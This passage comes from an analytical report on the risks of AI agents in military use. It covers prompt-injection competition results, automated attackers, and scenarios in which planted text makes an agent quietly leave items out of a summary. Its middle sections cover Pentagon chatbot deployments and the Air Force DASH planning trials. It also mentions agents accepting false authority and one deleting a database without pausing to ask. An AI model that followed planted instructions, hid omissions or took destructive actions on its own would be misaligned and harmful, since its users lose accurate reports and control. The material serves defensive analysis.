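Training models to be helpful adds to the problem, and Anthropic suspects it led to many of Claudius's bad deals. An agent also has few ways to check who is speaking. Claudius saw Barry's name and his claim about a rule, but it had no list of people entitled to set prices. Not all newer models are better at this. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

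### The 2025 attack competition

The newsroom prank shows that people can manipulate an agent, but not how often such attempts succeed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) measured this in a public competition held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their rules. The organisers, from the security firm Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, built 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, a medical assistant had to avoid revealing another patient's records. The agents ran on 22 leading models, whose names the organisers hid from the participants. AI judges scored the attacks, and government experts heard appeals.

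Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them succeeded, or roughly 3.4 per cent. Zou and colleagues also calculated success rates by user session, which were higher, at 5.7 per cent for direct attacks and 27.1 per cent for indirect ones. For attacks meant to make an agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2 and 36.8 per cent respectively. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of misbehaviour tested.

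The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. Within ten tries, most models had broken the rules in nearly every scenario. More capable models were not reliably safer. Attacks that beat the most robust models tended to beat the others too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. If a military office uses one agent to check another, the same text could therefore compromise both, a common-cause failure like Cash's. Using models from different developers should help, but some attacks worked across developers, so the checks would still not be independent.

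These rates do not predict how often attacks on working agents succeed, because the participants got immediate feedback, could retry at once and risked nothing if they failed.

A second competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), was closer to espionage because attackers had to leave no sign of the attack in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a user asks for any urgent emails. A planted message makes the agent mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which otherwise looks normal. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues regard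 the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. The fall in rates since 2025 is weak evidence of progress, because hiding the attack made the task harder.

### Newer models and persistent attackers

A fixed set of about 1,800 attacks that Gray Swan collected from its 2026 competitions provides better evidence of progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts at 8.5 per cent for Astra, against 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports a 1.0 per cent chance for Fable 5.1, also within 15 attempts, on a nearly identical set of Gray Swan's attacks. In another test, OpenAI left improper instructions on a simulated message board where a browsing agent would find them. Sol followed them in 52 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

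A determined enemy would look for new attacks, and a fixed set contains only known ones, so Gray Swan also trains an automated attacker, called Shade, which improves by practising on the test scenarios. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against two versions of Shade, and separately against attacks on an agent using a web browser. The added safeguards in these tests inspect incoming text for planted instructions and, in the browser test, also block dangerous actions.

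| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken, added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by screen and mouse | 200 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The poor coding results are due to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead of Fable 5.1 when a filter flags a request about hacking as possibly dangerous. Every success by the stronger attacker came through the older model, while Fable 5.1 resisted in all 2,826 requests it answered. A buyer who looked only at the main model's record would have missed this weakness. Anthropic also stresses that the test favours the attacker, which had trained on the same 40 scenarios. Real attackers usually do not know how their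 target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may expose them.

How much does patience help? If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, then over *n* attempts

*chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the model had a 4.7 per cent failure rate against a single strong attack. The formula predicts 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6 and 63 per cent. Repeated attempts helped the attacker considerably, but less than predicted, probably because almost no attacks worked in some scenarios. VentureBeat reports a similar rise for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen, from 17.8 per cent on the first attempt to 78.6 per cent by the 200th. Seven months later, in a comparable test, Fable 5.1 failed in two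 of 14 scenarios, or 14 per cent.

Attackers can automate this patience. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes an AI system the company trained to attack its own models, because the usual tests were no longer adequate for the latest ones. A state with enough computing power could presumably train one too. PromptArmor, the security company behind *FrontierBreach*, says it has successfully attacked leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in such findings, but they are consistent with the laboratories' own tests.

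### What a military enemy adds

A forecast based on civilian failures may understate the military risk, because most of the well-documented ones had no attacker. That is starting to change. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) describes criminals developing tools for such attacks. These criminals can profit from any agent that reads the page, while an enemy state can spend months on a single headquarters. It can also save a working attack for the day of an offensive, so years without an incident would be little evidence that the headquarters' agents are secure.

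Military deception is far older than AI agents. In 1943 British intelligence left a body carrying forged letters off the coast of Spain, and German commanders came to expect a landing in Greece and Sardinia rather than Sicily. Long's forged board papers worked in much the same way. But experienced officers believed the British letters, so the comparison is also a reason not to single out agents as vulnerable to deception.

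A deceiver can rehearse on an agent, which was not possible with a German officer. The Pentagon buys versions of commercial models, and an enemy can rent a similar model and try a text on it thousands of times. The rehearsal would be imperfect, because the enemy would not know the instructions, tools and filters around the military version unless its spies had discovered them.

Intelligence work is especially exposed because analysts have to read what enemies write. Suppose an agent summarises 400 captured documents, and text planted in one of them makes it ignore three that mention a bridge. The analyst receives a fluent summary with no sign that anything is missing, as in the scenario with the deadline email. Reading all 400 documents would reveal the gap, but the agent was meant to save the analyst that work. A quicker check would be an ordinary program that lists every document and requires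 the agent to write at least one line on each. This would catch omitted documents, but not misleading descriptions.

An enemy can also deceive an agent without giving it any instruction. If a captured report gives a deliberately false figure for how much weight the bridge can carry, an agent that repeats the figure has summarised the report correctly. Filters against prompt injection will not catch the lie. Armed forces have long handled this problem by grading each source for reliability and each report for credibility. An agent should keep those grades attached to every claim it repeats, because a summary without them could make a rumour look as reliable as a photograph.

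### Closed networks, vetted users and separated systems

A headquarters should be harder to fool than a newsroom. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the framework behind the department's security authorisation for its agents sets "clear operational boundaries". A closed network keeps out most web pages and outside emails, and makes it hard to send stolen documents out. Users are vetted and log in under their own names. The journalists were known colleagues too, but they had permission to cheat and nothing to lose, whereas a soldier who forged a commander's order could face a court martial. That threat should deter outright forgery more than exaggeration, such as a unit overstating its need for spare parts.

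Armed forces also have established ways to authenticate orders. Software could check a digital signature before an instruction reaches the agent, and reject any policy change that lacks one. This check would have blocked both Barry's invented rule and Long's board papers, as long as the agent could not waive it.

Dividing the work between two agents can limit the damage from deceptive text that gets in. One agent reads the untrusted material but has no permission to send, delete or order anything. It fills in a form with fixed fields, such as date, place and vehicle type, and a second agent with wider permissions sees only the form. An instruction hidden in a captured letter then has little chance of reaching the agent that can act on it. But a false place name still fits the form, so a person has to judge whether to believe it.

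These measures protect tasks in which a force works mainly on its own material. An outside enemy has few openings when an agent on a closed network drafts an after-action report from a unit's notes, prepares a leave roster or summarises maintenance records, though a malicious insider could still plant deceptive material. The protection is weaker on unclassified networks, where the Pentagon's 103,000 agents worked in April 2026, because staff there exchange email and files with the outside world. An agent that compares suppliers' offers, for example, reads text from companies the force does not control.

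Closing the network helps least with tasks that deliberately bring in enemy material, such as translating intercepted messages and searching foreign social media. It also does little for cyber defence, because an intruder can influence the logs that a defending agent reads. Some of the Pentagon's agents describe imagery, and Zou and colleagues note that attackers can hide instructions in the pixels of an image. A highly classified intelligence network may therefore hold more text written by enemies than an ordinary office network does.

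For these tasks, an agent's permissions matter more than its network. If an agent can only translate a captured letter, the worst result is a bad translation, which can be serious, but a linguist has time to check it. If the same agent can also send a drone to look at a place the letter mentions, whoever wrote the letter may be able to choose where the drone flies.

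## The first military chatbots and agents

The first language models that the Pentagon gave its staff were chatbots that drafted memos and answered questions. The most widely used of them, NIPRGPT, opened in June 2024. Two years later, the department announced agents that scan intelligence systems and suggest targeting options to commanders. Officials and users disclosed problems at each stage. Most were small, but they happened inside an armed force, so they are direct evidence about military use, unlike civilian failures.

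### Central Command's failed summaries

Central Command, the US headquarters for operations in the Middle East, turned to language models after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Meetings multiplied within a day, and outside bodies such as the National Security Council wanted to know what had happened in them. TechTarget's *Government use of AI by key U.S. military branches* describes an attempt to summarize recordings with the help of speech-recognition software. The attempt failed because the recipients disagreed about what was important. According to AFCEA's *U.S. Central Command Employs Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence*, the summaries also had to fit different templates, and the people presenting to the crisis team changed every time, so no single prompt worked reliably.

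Neither account attributes the problem to hallucination. A summary leaves most things out, so its writer has to know what the reader needs. Any large company would have the same difficulty, though its readers' needs would rarely change as fast as these readers' needs did that autumn.

In early 2024 the command got a model onto SIPRNet, the military's secret network. By October its chatbot, CENTGPT, had more than 500 users. Schuyler Moore, the command's chief technology officer, said that programmers liked it because they quickly notice when code does not work, and that officers who decide which documents the command may release used it for a first sorting. Moore also said it was better at finding the relevant passage in a long document than at combining many documents into a finished summary.

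Pointing to passages is safer than summarizing them because the reader sees the original words. If the model points to the wrong page, the reader loses a minute, whereas a wrong summary may go straight into a briefing. But the reader still doesn't see the passages the model missed. Sorting documents for release is riskier, because nobody can recall a secret once an ally or a newspaper has it. Moore described her staff's experience and gave no error rates for any of these uses.

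Every CENTGPT user had to sign a statement accepting responsibility for the output they presented. Moore said staff do check the output, and do so quickly because they know the subject. Signing the statement makes users accountable for errors but doesn't give them more time to find them.

### NIPRGPT and the Army's block

The Air Force Research Laboratory built NIPRGPT for NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* explains that leaders wanted an approved tool so that troops would not put sensitive data into public ones. TechTarget reports that NIPRGPT's creator, Collen Roller, had expected few people to use it. More than 80,000 tried it in the first three months, and about 700,000 had by the time it closed.

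The Army first deployed its own chatbot, CamoGPT, in spring 2024. It had about 10,000 users that October and 75,000 by August 2025, when Comanse (2025) described in *Army Intelligence* how it worked. The small team behind it hosted openly available models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral, on both the secret and the unclassified network, rather than training its own.

In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT. In Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025), the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, praised it as a way to gain experience. But he said he was not comfortable with its security, especially for personal information and, in a couple of instances, sensitive contract data, though he described no actual leak. He also wanted AI tools to keep the records that the public can request under freedom of information law.

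Yet NIPRGPT had an authorisation to operate, as the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) confirms. Officials in one service had examined its controls and accepted the risk, while officials in another considered the same product and refused it. This disagreement weakens the argument a Pentagon official made to Breaking Defense a year later, that an authorisation shows an agent is under rigorous control. An authorisation records one official's judgement, and another competent official may disagree.

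The Army's advice was inconsistent too. A month before the block, *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT* (Pharathikoune, 2025) recommended both tools for planning, as long as an expert reviewed every answer. One suggested prompt was for a division's ammunition allocation and a list of high-value targets. The guidance described CamoGPT as a platform for optimising maintenance and supply, whereas Comanse describes a general chatbot. A soldier who relied on the guidance might have asked CamoGPT to predict equipment failures and got a fluent answer with little basis.

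NIPRGPT closed on 31 December 2025. Users had three weeks to move their work, with no export tool, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. They would lose their chat history, and their uploaded files would not move to the new platform automatically. Official memos and slides should already have been in the Air Force's archives, so the loss may have been slight. The Army kept CamoGPT as a research platform, partly for testing agents, according to DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026).

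### What Task Force Lima found

While these chatbots spread, a Pentagon team called Task Force Lima was studying what they were good for. The deputy defence secretary had set it up in August 2023 within the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), and it reported in December 2024. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* lists hallucination, answers that nobody can explain, security weaknesses and limited methods of testing as problems. Even the most advanced pilot projects were short of computing power. The task force wanted the projects to continue, with testers embedded in the teams and plain guidance for users on what the models could not do.

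Civilian users had all of these problems in 2024. Some have eased since then, and the best models now rarely invent citations to published law, but computing power is still short. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, as saying of the rush to put AI into everything, "That scares me, mainly because of capacity." Stanley wants models of the right size for each task. Using smaller models would save computing power, but it could also bring back invented citations, because small models invented sections of Thai law far more often than larger ones.

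Network authorisation is a bigger problem for armed forces than for most companies, because the military has several separate networks and a system needs authorisation before it runs on any of them. Task Force Lima found that AI's security problems changed faster than this process could handle, and it asked for authorisations that the whole department would accept. A launch could still take months in 2026, as ChatGPT's did. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* dates the announcement to 9 February. OpenAI later expected a launch in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley (2026) in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. ChatGPT launched on 31 August, after what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, describes as months of security testing.

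That was 203 days, although testing may not explain all of them. A slow approval can leave staff with a model whose faults its maker has already fixed, but it also gives testers time to find new faults. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models would take away most of that time.

Combining unclassified data can also make it classified, a problem known as classification by aggregation. Suppose one unclassified file gives the date of a fuel delivery to a port, another shows that a brigade's leave has been cancelled, and a third shows that berths have been booked for two cargo ships. Together they show when the brigade will sail. If the files are in different offices, few people have reason to read all three. An agent that can search them all could work out the sailing date in a minute and include it in a briefing on an unclassified network. The agent would not have exceeded its permissions, and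 a filter that checks for secrecy markings would find none.

Companies face a milder version of this problem when scattered documents, read together, reveal a planned merger. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a pilot that will use AI to manage classification, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The pilot will help against aggregation only if the software judges what the documents reveal together as well as checking each one.

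### GenAI.mil's first users

CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) announced GenAI.mil, the successor to NIPRGPT, on 9 December, with Google's Gemini as its first model. Staff saw a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI", and people in one Army office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. Hegseth told everyone to start using the platform immediately. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* collects reactions from the first days, when the department had not yet provided formal training.

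An infantry corporal used the tool to draft standard procedures for his company, and it covered points he had not considered. A reservist found its 60-day training plans acceptable but generic and lacking military terminology. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use it until somebody told him which tasks it was for. The article raises the question of who would be to blame if the tool put a mistake into a rifle range safety assessment and someone got hurt.

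The most specific complaint came from a defence official, who said that the tool drew on stored copies of web pages unless the user switched this off. The official called this "catastrophic for accuracy", which is probably too strong, since Google reportedly marks the passages that come from those pages, and many of them will be correct. But a soldier who asked about a travel rule could get last year's version, and a beginner would not know to look for the setting. Most of the complaints are anonymous opinions, and this official seems to have preferred the older tools, but anyone with an account could have checked the default setting.

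The platform grew despite mixed reviews. DefenseScoop reported 1.1 million users in early February 2026, by which time all but one of the services had made GenAI.mil their preferred AI platform. Harper reports 1.7 million users in September, about 500,000 of whom used it nearly every day. A day later, Graham (2026) reported a senior official's higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The two figures cannot both be right if users were counted the same way, because weekly users cannot exceed total users to date.

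The starting figure is also doubtful. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) measures the rise from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million the following June. Another official, James Mazol, gave the same figure of 80,000 for the start of Trump's second term, 11 months earlier. NIPRGPT alone had reached 700,000 people by December. Measured from 700,000, the rise is only 114 per cent, though officials may have left NIPRGPT out because the Air Force ran it.

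### Agent Designer and Agent Network

Google's Agent Designer reached GenAI.mil in the spring of 2026. Staff describe a task in ordinary language, and the tool builds an agent for it. By mid-April, according to Breaking Defense, staff had built 103,000 agents and run 1.1 million sessions, where a session means one person using one agent once. The average was about 11 sessions per agent, but a popular agent can have thousands a week, so most of the others must have had very few. Many were probably experiments that their makers soon abandoned. By June CDAO counted "hundreds of thousands" of agents.

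The agents have been used in over a million sessions without a publicly known disaster. This is only modest evidence in their favour, because many of them write drafts, and reporters seldom hear about mistakes in drafts.

Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026, is far more ambitious. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* names Palantir and Lumbra among the main contractors. It also cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word fragment it produces, and will hallucinate when a task needs more. This argument is strongest for a model that answers immediately, but an agent can work through many steps or use an ordinary program for calculations.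 Only tests on realistic intelligence material would therefore show how often Agent Network is wrong.

A Pentagon intelligence security official who has no direct role in Agent Network told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. The reporter paraphrased the official as saying that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The official was otherwise enthusiastic about letting staff build agents, which makes the admission more credible. Reviewing each of April's 103,000 agents for an hour would take about 50 people a full year, and the offices that oversee AI are already short of staff. Reviewers would also have to repeat the work whenever a new model replaced the old one.

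Tighter permissions would reduce the harm from agents that nobody has reviewed, but they would not correct a single bad staff estimate.

### A report to Congress in five hours

Senior officials were more interested in saving time. According to Rogelberg, Emil Michael told a Hudson Institute event about loading his papers into the tool and having it "draft me a congressional report that would otherwise take 200 hours" in five hours.

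It is unclear whether anyone measured the time saved, and Michael named no report in that remark. The 200 hours are an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI, and the five hours may cover only the drafting. If a draft contained 300 factual statements and a person needed ten minutes to check each one, checking would add 50 hours and reduce the saving from 97.5 to 72.5 per cent. That would still be excellent, but an office that skipped the checking could report the higher figure.

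Jacob Glassman, another official, tells a similar story in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). A short-staffed team used GenAI.mil for a report to Congress, then came back about a week later and called the report the best they had written in five years. The team was judging its own work, and Glassman did not identify the report. He doubts that there will be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, just as it is hard to measure what offices gained by replacing typewriters with word processors. Unlike word processors, however, language models can invent figures, so offices that adopt them need to count errors as well as hours saved.

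The agents could plausibly save a lot of time, because language models are well suited to drafting from documents that staff already have. A fair test would assign similar reports to teams with and without the tool and have outsiders count the hours and errors, much as the Air Force's DASH trials compared human and machine planning. Until then, the department can count the hours its agents save far more easily than the mistakes they make, particularly if the intelligence security official is right about how hard they are to track.

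### Classified networks and other countries

The Pentagon has approved the models on GenAI.mil for unclassified work. Harper quotes Mazol as saying on 22 September 2026 that the department would also put frontier models, the most capable commercial ones, on its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, which have even tighter restrictions. The language models CENTGPT and CamoGPT already ran on the secret network, but far more people could soon be using far more capable models for classified work. In May the department had announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft, for operational use of their AI tools.

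Anthropic was not among them. It wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded freedom to use them for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal judge ruled the designation and the actions that followed "illegal and baseless" (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon continued to replace Anthropic's models. By 11 September, it was close to moving all its classified AI work elsewhere, with October as the target (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

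Changing models quickly is also risky because two models can behave very differently with the same permissions, as Sol and Astra did. Staff who have learned to spot one model's mistakes may miss those of its successor, though the new model might make fewer mistakes. Staff can check how the new model behaves by repeating their tests, if the deadline leaves them time.

All of these programmes are American. Australia's signals directorate helped write the five-country guidance on agents, but that guidance is general advice and does not describe a military pilot programme. In 2024 researchers at institutes linked to the Chinese army described ChatBIT, a military chatbot built on one of Meta's openly available models, but did not say whether any unit used it. Neither example shows whether British, Australian or Chinese staff have had the same trouble with summaries, default settings or agents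 that nobody tracks.

American information may become scarcer too. By late November 2026 the CDAO had a new name, the Super Intelligence Office, and a redesigned website. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts urged the Pentagon to tell the public more about the new office, as the old one used to. The old office published Task Force Lima's findings.

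## The US Air Force planning experiments

The US Air Force has timed its planners with and without AI tools and judged whether the resulting plans would work. Few other Pentagon programmes have done this in public. The Air Force calls each trial a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, and ran three in Las Vegas in 2025. The planners were battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The best tools did better than the record of civilian AI agents would suggest, but several of the published figures are easy to misread.

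The trials are based on a model of command that the Air Force developed in 2022. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model divides command into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management. Each trial covered one of those 13. DASH-1 covered what a force could do about something it had found, DASH-2 which weapon to use, and DASH-3 the full course of action, including the refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance that an attack needs.

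### DASH-1 and the seven-fold gain

In April 2025, four companies and a team of Air Force programmers spent two weeks building tools for American and Canadian battle managers. The tools had to suggest actions that were possible, permissible and desirable, from striking a target to rescuing or resupplying someone. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) explains that the battle managers first fought a simulated battle with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the new tools.

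Average decision time fell by a factor of seven. The tools responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, so most of the gain came from covering more problems rather than finding more answers to each. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the project, said the machines' errors were "on par with human error", but the Air Force published no error rate for the machines or the humans.

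The battle managers always used the tools after practising on a similar battle without them. Practice probably explains some of the seven-fold improvement, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Having half the crews start with the tools would have separated the effect of practice from that of the tools.

### DASH-2 and the 400-fold figure

Six companies and one in-house team took part in DASH-2 in July 2025. The task was to match weapons to targets in a simple battle between a red and a blue side. This was harder than it sounds because the available weapons included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers and cyber tools that Air Force crews seldom use.

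Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the project, told reporters that human staff had produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools had produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) turned this into a ratio:

*humans: 3 plans ÷ 960 seconds = 0.003125 plans per second*

*AI tools: 10 plans ÷ 8 seconds = 1.25 plans per second*

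*1.25 ÷ 0.003125 = 400*

The ratio combines how many more plans the tools wrote with how much faster they wrote them. A commander who wants one good plan cares more about the wait, which was 120 times shorter. Colonel John Ohlund, Cannon's successor, gave a much lower figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, saying the machines made recommendations "sixteen-fold faster". One participant put the human baseline at ten minutes, not 16. The officials were evidently timing different things, and 400 is the largest figure their numbers allow.

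Henley and Claude also gave different impressions of the quality of the AI's work. In the official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley wrote that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". A few days later, Claude said that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives his example of a tool that proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, even though cloud can hide the heat that such weapons home in on. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude added that two weeks was too little time to build in checks.

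Both accounts can be true, because humans also write plans that fail. The release mentions one supplier whose recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time, and a single correction would have raised that above 90 per cent. If the human crews' plans were also valid about 70 per cent of the time, the two were equally accurate, but about three in ten plans from each were still invalid. A reader of the release alone could easily have missed this.

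Plans with equal error rates can also differ in how hard they are to check. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors take more expertise to correct than blatant ones. A sergeant in the trial told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. He might notice the wrong sensor on an Air Force bomb but miss the same mistake in a plan built around a Navy destroyer.

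### DASH-3 and the best tool's 97 per cent

The third trial, in September 2025, again involved six companies and an in-house team, with battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that human crews took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 per cent of which were viable and tactically valid. The machines needed less than a minute, and the best reached 97 per cent. Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations.

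He also acknowledged the limits of the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had chosen problems outside the crews' normal training and deliberately put the crews under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The real networks and weapons data are classified, so everyone used unclassified approximations, and the crews couldn't rely on figures they knew. Instead, people and machines got the same briefing of about 20 pages. Unlike the software, the people forgot or misremembered parts of it when time ran short.

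Much of this made the humans look worse than they would in their usual work. But a real war would also bring stress and unfamiliar problems, especially if the Air Force has to plan with ships and satellites. The 48 per cent may therefore be a poor measure of these crews' general ability but a fair measure of how they would cope in their first week of such a war.

The data preparation favoured the winning tool. Its supplier had standardised all the figures, adjusted the spreadsheets and converted the written passages into a form its software could use. Ohlund did not say how long this took, or how well the tool would have done without it. The trial therefore tested the software together with the supplier's preparation work.

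The Air Force also compared its best tool with typical human performance. The highest of seven scores is partly luck. Suppose that all seven tools were equally good, with a true rate of 90 per cent, and that each wrote 30 plans. The chance that any one of them would get at least 29 right is about 18 per cent, so the chance that at least one would is

*1 − (1 − 0.18)⁷ ≈ 0.75*

In this invented case, a tool would usually score 97 per cent even though none was really that good. That much luck cannot explain the gap between 97 and 48, but it is a good reason to retest the winner on new problems. The Air Force has not released the other tools' scores, which would show how much a buyer gains from choosing well. The best human crew's score would also be useful.

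A plan judged valid could still need work. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the machines' plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a good start. Writing the course of action is also only one of the 13 decisions. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

It's also uncertain whether the developers had fixed the cloud problem. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers announced its effects manually, for instance by closing an airfield. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, the commander of the squadron that hosted the trial listed weather data among its main concerns, but Ohlund told Henley that weather was not a primary focus. A tool could have scored 97 per cent without having to choose between a heat-seeking weapon and another kind in cloudy weather.

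### Language models or other software

The Air Force did not name the suppliers of DASH-2 and DASH-3 or describe how their software worked. Some of the software probably included language models, since Ohlund warned about hallucination in models that have not learned military jargon. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the DASH-1 tools as "agentic AI". Raft, one of the suppliers in that trial, says it combined language models and agents with a separate decision engine. It claims the engine identified and responded to hostile formations with 99 per cent success, but that task is narrower than writing a valid plan.

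Other details suggest that conventional software did at least part of the work. Claude explained the DASH-2 errors by saying that the developers had to include all the right factors in the algorithm, and one correction would have fixed about a fifth of a supplier's recommendations. An ordinary program that scores each combination of aircraft and weapon would fail and recover this way. If it had no entry for cloud, it would recommend the heat-seeking weapon every time. "Hallucination", the word in The War Zone's headline, is probably the wrong term for such an omission.

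This difference matters for comparisons with the civilian cases because a program that calculates fuel and distance by fixed rules cannot invent a paragraph of the rules of engagement. A DASH-3 tool built mainly in that way would be weak evidence about what Agent Designer's users can expect. As far as anyone has reported, the tools also acted only inside a simulation, mostly by proposing options to a person, so they had no live database to delete.

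### Six thousand options in an hour

Two suppliers in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in one hour. At a minute per option, a person would need 100 hours to read one supplier's output and five hours to read the 300 or so options for a single problem. The software ranked the options by the commander's intent and the changing situation, so a battle manager could start at the top instead of reading them all.

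The time the tools save therefore depends on how far down the list someone reads. The table compares the 16 minutes the human crews took with the time a person would need to check the plans, assuming one minute per plan. The first three rows use Claude's figures, and the last uses the 300 options.

| Plans that a person checks | Time, including the machine's | Compared with 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|
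| None | 8 seconds | 120 times faster |
| The top 3 | About 3 minutes | 5 times faster |
| All 10 | About 10 minutes | 1.6 times faster |
| All 300 | About 5 hours | 19 times slower |

The seven-fold gain in DASH-1, which timed people and tools together, is close to the figure in the second row. It is a much better guide to what a headquarters would gain than the 400-fold figure, which excludes the time a person needs to read the plans.

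A gain of that size could still be very useful. Suppose a tanker aircraft has to turn for home in 20 minutes and a crew must replan a strike before then. If the crew takes 19 minutes to write the plan, it has one minute to look for mistakes, but a tool that writes the plan in one minute would leave 19. The extra time makes a careful check possible, provided the commander uses it for checking instead of ordering the strike 18 minutes earlier.

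Filtering can save more time. An ordinary program could reject every plan that sends a heat-seeking weapon into cloud, or an aircraft further than its fuel allows, before a person sees the list. But a filter catches only the faults someone has thought of, and a ranking can put plans with other faults at the top. If a tool ignores cloud and the heat-seeking weapon is nearest, the five best-ranked plans may all use it.

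If 70 per cent of plans are valid and their faults are independent, the chance that all three plans on a shortlist are bad is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. If one missing factor, such as the weather, spoils every plan for a given problem, the chance can be as high as 30 per cent. Reading more of the list helps little with such a common-cause failure, and asking a weather officer one question would help more.

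The pace of military work differs from that of the civilian cases mainly because an enemy helps to set it. The PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds, but nobody needed the job done that fast, and a pause to ask the founder would have cost almost nothing. A battle manager who pauses may lose the target, or the aircraft. Whether a check is worth the wait depends on a comparison:

*share of plans that are bad and that the check would catch × harm from a bad plan > harm from the delay*

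If a bad plan does as much harm as an hour's delay, and a check catches two-thirds of bad plans, the check is worth up to 12 minutes when the tool is wrong 30 per cent of the time and a little over one minute when it is wrong 3 per cent of the time. Better tools justify quicker checks in ordinary cases. A strike on the wrong building usually does far more harm than an hour's delay, so a long check is justified even when the tool is very good. Deciding how long to check also requires knowing the tool's error rate on the kind of problem at hand, and the trials measured it only in their own scenarios.

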